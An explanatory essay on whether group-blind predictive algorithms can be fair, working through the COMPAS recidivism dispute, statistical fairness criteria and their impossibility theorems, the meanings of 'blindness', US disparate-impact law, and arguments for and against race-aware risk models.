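# Whether Predictive Algorithms That Ignore Group Membership but Treat Groups Differently Can Be Fair

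## Risk scores, fairness measures and the COMPAS dispute

A predictive algorithm uses facts about a person to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan, an applicant will do a job well, or a defendant will commit another crime. Banks, employers and courts act on such estimates. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study when they may do so, especially when the predictions burden one group more than another. The hard case is an algorithm that never receives a person's race or sex and predicts about equally well for every group, but still labels far more members of one group high-risk. An algorithm that doesn't take group membership as an input is usually called group-blind, though some of its inputs may be proxies, which carry information about the group without naming it.

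Much of the debate goes back to a 2016 argument over whether the COMPAS software was biased against Black defendants. The two sides reached opposite conclusions from the same data because they measured fairness differently.

### From a score to a flag

A risk score is a number that an algorithm assigns to a person and that users interpret as the probability of some outcome. If the score for reoffending is 0.7, about seven in ten people with that score should go on to reoffend. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) represents each person as a list of recorded features. The procedure cannot distinguish between two people with identical lists, even if they differ in other ways. It can only sort the lists into bins and assign a probability to each bin.

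A court has to either release or detain a person, so it sets a threshold and labels everyone who scores above it "high-risk". The two possible errors are false positives, who are labeled high-risk but do not reoffend, and false negatives, who are not labeled high-risk but do reoffend. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives.

Where to put the threshold depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, and Castro points out in *Just Machines* that this is a matter of values. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as flagging a harmless person. Someone who accepts a ratio of c and wants to minimize expected harm should flag everyone whose probability of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + c). This threshold is about 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about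 6% at a ratio of 15. Two courts that agree about every defendant's risk could therefore flag very different numbers of people.

The complaint that an algorithm "treats groups differently" can mean several things. It may mean that the algorithm applies different rules, say by flagging Black defendants at a score of 5 and white defendants only at 7. It may mean that a single rule flags a larger share of one group than of another. Or it may mean that, among people who would not reoffend, members of one group are mistakenly flagged more often. A police force that requires recruits to be 180 cm tall applies one rule to men and women and makes no errors about anyone's height, yet it turns away far more women. To turn away men and women at equal rates, it would need different rules, with a separate minimum height for each sex.

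### The Broward County figures

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called equivant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, many American states and localities use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, and it does not base its predictions on race. ProPublica, the American news organisation that investigated it, described a set of 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of those items record a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The company keeps the formula secret, but it told ProPublica's reporters that the factors include education and whether the defendant has a job. The software returns a score from 1 to 10,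 with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. These scores rank people by risk, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending.

ProPublica published its investigation, "Machine Bias", in May 2016 and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release while awaiting trial. The best-known figures in the debate therefore describe pretrial defendants and do not measure sentencing outcomes.

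The reporters matched each score to county criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a recidivist, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They calculated error rates for the 7,214 people with two years of records, treating a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Their counts for Black and white defendants give the following figures.

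| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged (medium or high score) | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those not rearrested | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Not flagged, among those rearrested | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

The accusation was based on the fourth row, which shows the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the algorithm predicted to have it. Of 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, 805 had a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the algorithm missed, was higher for white defendants, so those who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have been rated low-risk.

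Differences in criminal history account for part of this gap. When Chouldechova reanalysed the data, the odds of being flagged among people who were not rearrested were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how the reporters had assembled the two-year file, which put the overall recidivism rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the central finding stands. But the base rates in the table (the share of each group for whom the outcome occurs) are too high, and so are the predictive values in its last row.

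The other weakness, which is harder to repair, is that the recorded outcome, or label, is rearrest rather than crime. Chouldechova notes that, according to the FBI, American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some people counted here as non-reoffenders surely did reoffend. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, both the base rates and the error rates are misleading.

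### The replies

Northpointe commissioned its own analysis of the data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. Its main argument was that, as the last row of the table shows, about the same proportion of flagged people in each racial group were later rearrested. A judge could therefore infer much the same thing from a flag whatever the defendant's race.

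Both sides of the dispute count the same 805 Black and 349 white defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged, but they divide by different totals. As a share of the defendants in each group who were not rearrested, the rates are 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, which looks much harsher on Black defendants. As a share of the defendants in each group who were flagged, the rates are 37% and 41%, which looks slightly harsher on white defendants. A defendant who does not intend to reoffend has reason to care about the first pair of rates, while a judge deciding how far to trust a flag needs the second.

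Northpointe also objected that the reporters had merged the medium and high categories and ignored the difference in base rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* is more convincing than Northpointe on the merger, because even when only high scores counted as a flag, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Its reply on base rates is wrong. It cites the likelihood ratio, the rate of flags among reoffenders divided by the rate among everyone else, which was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones, and concludes that a white defendant with a medium or high score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But its own table shows that 63% of Black defendants with such scores reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending,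 and Black defendants in the data had higher odds to begin with.

*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, was the most detailed rebuttal. Using 5,278 of the same defendants, they found that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at roughly the same rate. In the low category, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants were rearrested, compared with 56% and 53% in the medium category and 75% and 73% in the high category. Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction. The small gaps, if they are a bias at all, favour Black defendants, who were rearrested somewhat more often than white defendants with the same label.

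Flores and colleagues also objected to the reporters' methods. Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation and parole, but the reporters tested them on people awaiting trial. This criticism is valid, though it applies mainly to the county, which was itself using the scales on people awaiting trial. They also objected to collapsing three risk categories into two, since COMPAS estimates probabilities and does not classify people as certain to reoffend or not. But when they redid the calculation with only high scores counted as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates were still 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, so the gap does not depend on the choice of cutoff. They endorsed neither COMPAS itself nor the use of risk assessment at sentencing.

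Castro observes that both parties were right about the facts. COMPAS had very different false positive rates across races, and a given score corresponded to roughly the same risk in each race. Deciding which finding bears on fairness requires saying what a fair predictor would have to do.

### Four statistical criteria

A statistical criterion of fairness requires some relation between predictions and outcomes to be the same for every group. Such criteria are appealing partly because anyone with the predictions and outcomes can check them without seeing inside the algorithm, which helps when the formula is a trade secret. The philosopher Brian Hedden lists eleven criteria, many of them closely related, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Following the COMPAS dispute requires only four of them.

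Statistical parity requires the algorithm to flag the same share of each group. COMPAS failed this test in Broward County, where the shares were 59% and 35%. This criterion is the closest to the idea of equal burdens, and it has an obvious use in hiring or university admissions, where a law or an institution may want each group to receive a proportional share of places. Chouldechova finds it hard to justify for predicting crime. If one group reoffends more than another, even an algorithm that predicted reoffending perfectly would violate it.

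Equal error rates, which computer scientists also call error rate balance or equalized odds, require every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The rationale is that people who behave the same way should fare equally well. To see the effect of unequal rates, suppose that everyone who is flagged spends an extra 100 days in custody. Chouldechova shows that the average difference in penalty between the non-reoffenders of two groups is then 100 days multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. In Broward County, where the gap was about 21 percentage points, Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would serve on average about 21 days more than their white counterparts.

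Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, requires that the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group. This was Northpointe's standard, and COMPAS came close to meeting it. COMPAS did less well when the same test was applied to unflagged people, since 65% of unflagged Black defendants and 71% of unflagged white defendants were not rearrested.

Calibration within groups applies to scores before anyone sets a threshold. It requires that in every group, people with a score of x have the outcome at rate x. Chouldechova uses a weaker version, which requires the rate at each score to be the same across groups but not to equal the score. Only this version makes sense for a ranking from 1 to 10. Calibration matters because a score should be equally good evidence about anyone who receives it. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County, but apparently not by sex. ProPublica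 found that 61.2% of men labeled high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so the label overstated women's risk relative to men's.

Calibration does not guarantee equal predictive value. For example, two groups might have perfectly calibrated scores and the same flagging threshold of 0.5. If most of the flagged people in one group score near 0.9 and most of those in the other score near 0.55, about 90% of the people flagged in the first group will reoffend, compared with about 55% in the second.

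### Why the criteria conflict

Each of these requirements sounds like something a careful designer could simply build in. The trouble begins when base rates differ.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend. A tool flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, so the false negative rate is 30% in both. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags do reoffend, so a flag is equally good evidence about a member of either group. These figures determine every other number in the example.

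| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders with a flag | 350 | 140 |
| Non-reoffenders with a flag | 150 | 60 |
| Reoffenders without a flag | 150 | 60 |
| Non-reoffenders without a flag | 350 | 740 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

In each group, 70% of the people the tool flags must be reoffenders. The tool catches 350 reoffenders in group A, so it flags 500 people there, 150 of them wrongly. It catches 140 in group B, so it flags 200 people, 60 of them wrongly. The wrongly flagged people are 30% of the 500 in group A who do not reoffend, but only 7.5% of the 800 in group B. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, although the tool applies the same standard to both groups.

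Chouldechova puts this into a single equation. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend), and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. As a proportion of the group, wrongly flagged people number FPR × (1 − p) and correctly flagged people number (1 − FNR) × p. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives:

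FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A, the false positive rate is 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.30. For group B, the first factor falls to 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and the other two are unchanged, so the rate is 0.075. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, an imperfect tool must have different false positive rates for them.

A designer can choose which equality to give up. If the tool must also have a 30% false positive rate in group B while still catching 70% of reoffenders, it has to flag 240 people who would not reoffend along with 140 who would, so only 37% of its flags in group B are correct. If the false positive rate in group A must instead fall to 7.5%, with flags as reliable as before, the tool can catch only 17.5% of that group's reoffenders. There is a similar trade-off in the Broward County data. Chouldechova calculates that to match the white false positive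 rate while keeping the predictive value at the white level, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

She suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let predictive values differ, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each race. That would reduce one kind of different treatment by introducing another, because the court would apply different rules to defendants of different races.

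Kleinberg and colleagues proved a corresponding result for risk scores rather than flags, using three conditions. The first is calibration within groups. The other two adapt equal error rates to scores. People who will reoffend must have the same average score in each group ("balance for the positive class"), and so must people who will not ("balance for the negative class"). Risk scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

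Groups A and B illustrate the proof. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. By the balance conditions, both numbers are the same in A as in B. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of reoffenders in it, so 500x + 500y = 500 in group A and 800x + 200y = 200 in group B. The first equation simplifies to x + y = 1 and the second to 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every reoffender has a score of 1 and everybody else has a score of 0. If both groups had contained 500 reoffenders, the two equations would have been identical and other solutions would exist, though a given tool might still fail to meet the conditions. For example, giving everyone a score of 0.5 would meet all three conditions, but a court could not use the scores to tell who is more dangerous.

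A judge who assigned probabilities from experience would face the same limit. Giving the algorithm each person's race would not remove it, because the theorem covers rules with and without that information. Calibrated scores also cannot satisfy statistical parity here, because each group's average score must equal its base rate, and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) calculate how much unfairness must remain when neither holds. For scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, but not necessarily within each group, the weighted sum of the violations of the three conditions equals the mean squared error of the predictions multiplied by a measure of how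 unevenly reoffending is distributed between the groups. That measure is one group's share of the reoffenders minus its share of the non-reoffenders.

If everyone in the example with a flag is scored 0.70 and everyone without one is scored 0.16, matching the reoffending rates of those two sets of people, the mean squared error is about 0.16. Group A accounts for 71% of the reoffenders and 38% of the others, a difference of 0.33. Multiplying the error by this difference gives total unfairness of about 0.053. Roughly a third of the total comes from A's non-reoffenders scoring higher than B's. The rest is miscalibration among people without a flag, of whom 30% reoffend in A and 7.5% in B. Adjusting the scores without changing their accuracy shifts unfairness between these categories but doesn't change the total. Making the scores less accurate increases the total, and making them more accurate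 reduces it. However, violations in opposite directions cancel in the sum, so individual violations can be large even when the total is small.

The theorems also treat who will reoffend as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead lets people decide whether to obey the law partly in response to the decision rule they face. A rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive value, even for groups in quite different circumstances. Chouldechova's equation implies that an imperfect tool can do this only if the rule equalizes the groups' base rates. That may be possible for a tax authority choosing whom to audit, but the result is of little use to a court that cannot change the base rates among the defendants already before it.

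### Whether any criterion is what fairness requires

These results pose a dilemma only if fairness imposes both of the requirements that cannot be met together, and the theorems do not show that it imposes either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Green and Hu, who make this point bluntly, saying that to call such an incompatibility an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The results are often read more pessimistically. Kleinberg and colleagues write that, outside the two exceptions, any assignment of scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias", but such criticisms can be mistaken.

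The maxim "treat like cases alike" can support either equal error rates or calibration, depending on what makes two people alike. It supports equal error rates if they are alike when they go on to do the same thing, and calibration if they are alike when the evidence about them is the same. Adding more criteria will not settle the matter, because the main result of *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) is that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a predictor is fair.

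Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of the eleven criteria that could be a requirement of fairness. If so, the requirements of fairness do not conflict here, and COMPAS's unequal error rates do not by themselves make it unfair. Castro holds that equal false positive rates and calibration each capture only the impartial application of rules, and that an algorithm can satisfy either one and still be wrongfully biased. Anyone who thinks people are owed both calibration and equal error rates must accept that nearly every real risk score wrongs somebody. Deciding which of these measures, if any, fairness requires takes an argument about what people are owed when an algorithm makes predictions about them.

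## What it means for an algorithm to be blind to group

Whether leaving race out of a tool such as COMPAS makes it "blind" to race depends on what "blind" means, and people use the word in at least four senses. They may mean that the algorithm does not receive the group label, that it receives neither the label nor known proxies for it, that its predictions are statistically independent of group, or that no chain of causes leads from a person's group to the prediction. Three examples illustrate the differences: a postcode, a count of prior arrests, and a set of inputs that together reveal race exactly.

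### Four kinds of blindness

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) give a precise definition of blindness to group, which they call "anti-classification", a term from legal scholarship. They divide the information about a person into protected traits, such as race and sex, and everything else. A rule satisfies anti-classification if two people who match on everything else always get the same decision. Rules that use postcode or prior arrests can meet this definition, and so can a rule whose other inputs reveal race exactly. In that case, people of different races never match on those inputs, so the rule could add ten points to every Black defendant's score and still count as blind.

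An algorithm could also leave out proxies for group membership, but it is hard to decide which inputs count as proxies. Postcode would probably be excluded first. Prior arrests are harder to classify, because they depend partly on where the police patrol and partly on what the person did. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, shows that neither courts nor programmers have a settled definition of a proxy. Courts have applied the term to geographic location and ancestry, but have refused to apply it to pending criminal charges or to hairstyles closely associated with race. Some less obvious variables, such as online purchases, may track race more closely than postcode does. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every input in common use has some correlation with race. A strict ban on proxies would therefore leave little to predict with.

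Checking inputs one at a time also misses combinations that reveal group membership. Suppose a questionnaire has two yes-or-no items. In group A, half the people answer yes to both and half answer no to both. In group B, half answer yes only to the first and half answer yes only to the second. Half of each group says yes to each item, so neither answer alone gives any clue to a person's group, but the two together always identify it, because matching answers mean group A and differing answers mean group B. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Real data are rarely this neat, but a model with hundreds of inputs can combine many weak clues to a person's group.

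Statistical independence restricts the predictions instead of the inputs. A person's score must reveal nothing about their group, which for flags amounts to statistical parity. A designer can keep postcode and prior arrests as inputs by correcting for differences between groups, for instance by ranking each person's arrests only against those of people of the same race. Three arrests in a heavily policed group might then count the same as two in another. But this correction requires everyone's race, or a set of inputs that reconstructs it. An algorithm can therefore achieve independence by using the label that anti-classification forbids. When base rates differ, scores that satisfy independence also cannot be calibrated within groups.

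The causal requirement is the strictest. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden suggests that an algorithm is unfair to people in virtue of their group only if group membership causes or explains how it treats them. He notes that this includes indirect causes, where group membership produces another trait that leads to the treatment. Using postcode then violates the requirement wherever discrimination shaped where people could live, and using prior arrests violates it wherever race affects whom the police stop. Using income or schooling would often violate it too. Some researchers therefore block only some causal paths, which requires judging which ones are suspect.

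Inputs can pass the causal test even when they reconstruct race exactly. A combination of postcode, income and arrests fails for the reasons just given. But a person's race did not cause their ancestry or their parents' birthplaces, even though other people use these facts to assign them a race. A ban on causal paths from race to the prediction would therefore allow these inputs, although few people would call a score based on ancestry race-blind.

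| Requirement | Postcode | Prior arrests | Inputs that reconstruct race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group label | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No known proxies | Usually excluded | Disputed | Missed if each looks harmless alone |
| Predictions independent of group | Allowed with a correction | Allowed with a correction | Allowed, and useful for the correction |
| No causal path from group | Excluded where race affected housing | Excluded where race affects policing | Depends on what caused the inputs |

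When developers describe a tool as race-blind, they usually mean only that they left out the label.

### The case for leaving race out

The legal ideal of ignoring race is older than predictive algorithms. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation, and Justice Harlan, the only dissenter, wrote that "our constitution is color-blind". In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) trace much of the later belief that fair procedures must ignore race back to this dissent. For risk scores, the ideal implies that two defendants with the same record should get the same score.

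Issues in Science and Technology's *What is "Fair"?* quotes Stanford researchers who imagined answering ProPublica's criticism by giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants. The researchers said they would consider this a violation of equal treatment. Many people would agree, but the example supports equal scores for equal risks, which is a different rule from equal scores for equal records. The two rules conflict whenever people with the same record differ in risk by group.

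Another argument concerns the risk of error. Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, cite work by the philosophers Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil on profile evidence, which is evidence that members of some group are more likely to have committed a certain crime. If a trial court admits such evidence, innocent defendants who fit the profile face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants. Di Bello and O'Neil think the state owes innocent people equal protection against that risk. Someone who accepts this principle for trials has some reason to object when a defendant's race raises their risk score at sentencing.

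Blindness also appeals to people who think a court should judge a defendant as an individual. On this view, a court can fairly hold a man's three convictions against him, but not how often other men of his race reoffend. But every risk score applies to one person a rate observed among others. A 20-year-old gets a high score partly because other 20-year-olds reoffended. A defender of blindness can reply that convictions at least reflect something the defendant did, while race does not. That difference is real, but it is also a reason not to use age or postcode, and typical tools use age.

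### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race, while disparate impact means applying a neutral practice that burdens one group more, without adequate justification. Someone who uses an algorithm without race as an input has a good defence against a claim of disparate treatment but may have none against a claim of disparate impact.

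The Constitution mainly regulates treatment. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection forbids government agents to act with a discriminatory purpose. If a state classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest. A neutral policy with unequal effects is usually lawful, though *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* notes an exception for policies that officials adopt because they will harm a racial group.

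The doctrine of disparate impact comes largely from statutes, mainly on employment and housing. The leading case is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). As Corbett-Davies and Goel recount, the company had required a high school diploma for promotion since 1955, which excluded most of its Black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal, regardless of the company's motive. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same disparity would have been lawful. Since these statutes do not cover sentencing, a defendant who shows that a blind risk score flags Black people more often has a much weaker legal case than a job applicant with the same evidence.

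The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions in its rules for recipients of its funding, including police departments and state courts. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a report from the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, accuses the order of "fundamentally misunderstanding the law". The order did not repeal any statute, and workers can still sue under the disparate-impact provisions that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991.

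The change matters for algorithms because unequal effects may be all an outsider can show. The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* points out that many systems are too secret or too complex for anyone to check whether they use a protected trait. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, are more optimistic about proof. They argue that a human gatekeeper's reasons are hard to isolate, whereas an investigator can run an algorithm repeatedly under controlled conditions and measure the disparity. They are right when the investigator has access to the algorithm, but a defendant scored by a trade-secret formula often cannot run it.

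### Three objections to restricting inputs

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call the policy of excluding protected traits the "restricted inputs strategy". They reject it for three reasons that need different replies.

A practical objection to ignoring group membership is that it doesn't work, because the remaining inputs carry the same information. For example, the average temperature of a neighbourhood looks irrelevant to race. But American lenders used to deny loans in Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, and those neighbourhoods are now hotter than others because they have more pavement and fewer trees. A lending model that used temperature could therefore penalise applicants for the effects of redlining without anyone intending it.

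Some statisticians reply that a designer can remove an input's proxy effect. Suppose group A reoffends at 50% and group B at 20%, wherever they live. Two districts, North and South, have equal populations, but North is 80% group A and South is 20% group A. A model given only the district would predict 44% for North and 26% for South. If the designer includes group when fitting the model, the effect of district disappears. The designer can then score everyone as if they had the population's average group membership, which gives everybody 35%. District no longer acts as a proxy for group, but the scores can't distinguish between people, and they are too low for group A and too high for group B.

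*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* raises the deeper problem that there may be no separate "race" to subtract from facts such as ancestry and birthplace, because officials have long used those facts to decide what race a person is. This is more an objection to calling the adjusted model colour-blind than to the arithmetic, which still removes whatever the recorded category predicts. But I think a defender of blindness has a simpler answer. If the aim is that no official should treat a defendant differently for being Black, a remaining disparity shows only that the rule does less than its critics want, not that it failed. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) is harsher, arguing that excluding inputs closely correlated with race is superficial at best and can be counterproductive.

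The moral objection is that blindness would be a bad goal even if it worked. Neutral rules have equal effects only if people start from a reasonably just position. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that otherwise neutrality preserves existing disadvantages and insults people by implying that the injustice they experience is not real.

However, a court can ignore race when scoring defendants and still accept that society is unjust. It may doubt that a sentencing formula is the place to correct that injustice. Harlan also wrote his dissent in a deeply unjust society, against officials who were using race to subordinate people. The less we trust the officials who run an institution, the more reason we have to bar them from using race. But this argument has limits, because officials can discriminate without mentioning race, as Southern states did when they used literacy tests to stop Black citizens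 from voting.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach give most weight to a third objection, that blindness hides the effect of injustice on a prediction. If the algorithm has no information about race, the people who rely on it can't tell how much race and its social consequences affected a score. They may then act on the score as though it were conclusive.

The best reply is to record race without using it to make predictions. ProPublica needed such records to compare error rates. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly distinguishes collecting racial information from using it, with the US census as an example. An audit like ProPublica's reveals the disparity, but not how much of it comes from policing, poverty or anything else. Adding race to the model would not reveal that either. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach themselves say that we learn little about how injustice produces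 an outcome by including a "race" variable. They are really asking for causal evidence, which both blind and race-aware models usually lack.

### When the same fact predicts different things

The strongest case for using a protected trait is that leaving it out can make the scores wrong. Sex is the clearest example. COMPAS overstated women's risk in Broward County, where Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and the two-point difference held across the scale. A judge who applied one cutoff to both sexes would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason, and its Supreme Court said in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that this promotes accuracy. The court did not decide whether the practice violates equal protection.

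Group membership can also change what another input means. Purves and Davis discuss stable housing, which might predict reoffending well for white defendants and poorly for Black ones. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants of each race, half of them with unstable housing, who reoffend at these invented rates:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Score without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable housing | 60% | 40% | 50% |
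| Stable housing | 20% | 40% | 30% |

If the court flags anyone who scores 45% or above, the blind score flags all 500 Black defendants with unstable housing, though housing has no bearing on their risk. These include 300 of the 600 Black defendants who would not have reoffended. If the score takes race into account, the court flags none of the 500, and nothing changes for white defendants. The court then misses the 200 who would reoffend, but they are no riskier than the other Black defendants, whom neither score flags. Both groups reoffend at 40% overall, so these results don't depend on one race being more dangerous than the other.

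Something similar may be happening with PATTERN, a tool that helps decide which federal prisoners qualify for early release and does not use race as an input. Route Fifty's *Criminal justice algorithms* (2022) uses the housing example to suggest how designers might reduce PATTERN's inequalities, and warns that adding race would raise legal concerns. A review quoted by Sipes, in *Risk Assessment Still Has Issues Regarding Race Disparities*, found signs that the tool overpredicts reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people, which suggests that the same score does not mean the same risk for every group.

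Skeem and Lowenkamp (2020), in *Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism*, compared algorithms that had access to race, omitted it, or "blinded" its effects. The algorithms predicted arrest for a violent crime in a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. Each algorithm had a 71% to 72% chance of scoring a randomly chosen reoffender higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, but the correlation between score and race ranged from zero to 0.21.

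Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that giving an algorithm access to race can maximise calibration and minimise the imbalance in error rates. It can't fully achieve both if base rates differ, and in their study, algorithms that improved one kind of balance worsened another. Using race mainly changed how the errors were distributed. All the algorithms ranked people about equally well, so the study gives little support to the claim that ignoring race makes predictions much less accurate overall.

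### Whether separate tracks are unfair

A model that weights housing differently for Black and white defendants can give two people with identical records different scores because of their race, which seems to violate equal treatment.

Hellman thinks the law may allow it. She distinguishes generalising about people from generalising about the reliability of evidence. A police officer who stops Black drivers because of their supposed crime rate generalises about Black people. An officer looking for a suspect whom a witness described as Black generalises only about how reliable witnesses are. Hellman puts the housing model in the second category, because it generalises about what housing indicates, given a person's race. She adds that race affects the score only indirectly, by determining which other facts count.

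Purves and Davis reject both points, and I think they are right. Getting from "housing predicts little for Black defendants" to a score for a particular man requires a further generalisation about Black people, that those with his housing history reoffend at a certain rate. On indirectness, they imagine two defendants, one white and one Black, each with two drug convictions and six points from other factors. The white track adds two points per conviction and the Black track adds one, because police target Black Americans for drug arrests. Because of race alone, the white defendant reaches ten points, the threshold for high risk, while the Black defendant gets eight. Moving the racial adjustment from the first step of the calculation to the last could leave every score the same, so its position can't matter morally.

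Part of Hellman's distinction still holds. The model in the housing example doesn't rely on the assumption that one race is more dangerous, whereas a tool that lowers every woman's score does rely on the assumption that women are less dangerous than men with the same record. People who find racial generalisations insulting may reasonably object less to models like the first. Courts might not draw the same distinction. Hellman argues that the law is less of a barrier than many assume, and *Race-Aware Algorithms* agrees that awareness of race does not by itself trigger special scrutiny. But Hellman wrote before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, and her argument is probably harder to win now.

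Purves and Davis defend separate tracks on other grounds. Better predictions can lower the false positive rate for both races, which helps the average harmless defendant of either race. Some individuals lose, but they include members of both groups, and race alone doesn't identify them. If only Black defendants had a higher threshold, by contrast, every white defendant would have reason to prefer the other group's rule.

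This won't satisfy the white defendant with ten points, who can cite a Black defendant with the same record and a lower label. But in the housing example, the blind model flags Black defendants because of a pattern that holds only among white ones, and they too can complain that the court judged them by other people's behaviour. Since defendants can make this complaint about either model, I don't think separate tracks are unfair merely because they are separate.

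The more serious worry is that the data may be biased. Suppose two groups offend at the same rate of 30%, but the police catch two-thirds of the offenders in one and one-third in the other. The recorded rearrest rates are then 20% and 10%. A race-aware model will learn this difference and give one group twice the score for the same conduct, while a blind model with no proxies for race would give everyone 15% if the groups are the same size. Here blindness protects people from a biased label. Corbett-Davies and Goel likewise limit their case for group-specific models to cases where the label is accurate. Violent arrests, which Skeem and Lowenkamp used, are probably less distorted than drug arrests. A court that can't show its label is accurate has good reason to keep race out of the model.

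### Coins without labels

Hedden describes a case in which blindness and calibration conflict even though history, policing and doubtful data play no part. Everyone in two rooms has a coin, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The chance of heads is 0.1 for each coin in room A and 0.3 for each coin in room B. The coins are unlabeled, so the room is the only useful information.

With 100 people in each room, about 10 coins in A and 30 in B will land heads. A blind algorithm has no information that distinguishes one person from another, so it might give everyone a score of 0.2. That is correct on average across both rooms but too high for A and too low for B. No other single score works either, because calibration within groups requires 0.1 for everyone in A and 0.3 for everyone in B. Assigning different scores at random would not help, because among people with any given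 score, those in A would still get heads 10% of the time and those in B 30%.

The gain in accuracy is small, with mean squared error falling from 0.16 to 0.15. The effect on decisions can be much larger. An official who penalises anyone with a score above 0.25 would penalise no one using the blind algorithm, but everyone in room B using the calibrated one, including the 70 or so whose coins land tails. With a cutoff of 0.15, the official would penalise everyone using the blind algorithm, but only those in room B using the calibrated one.

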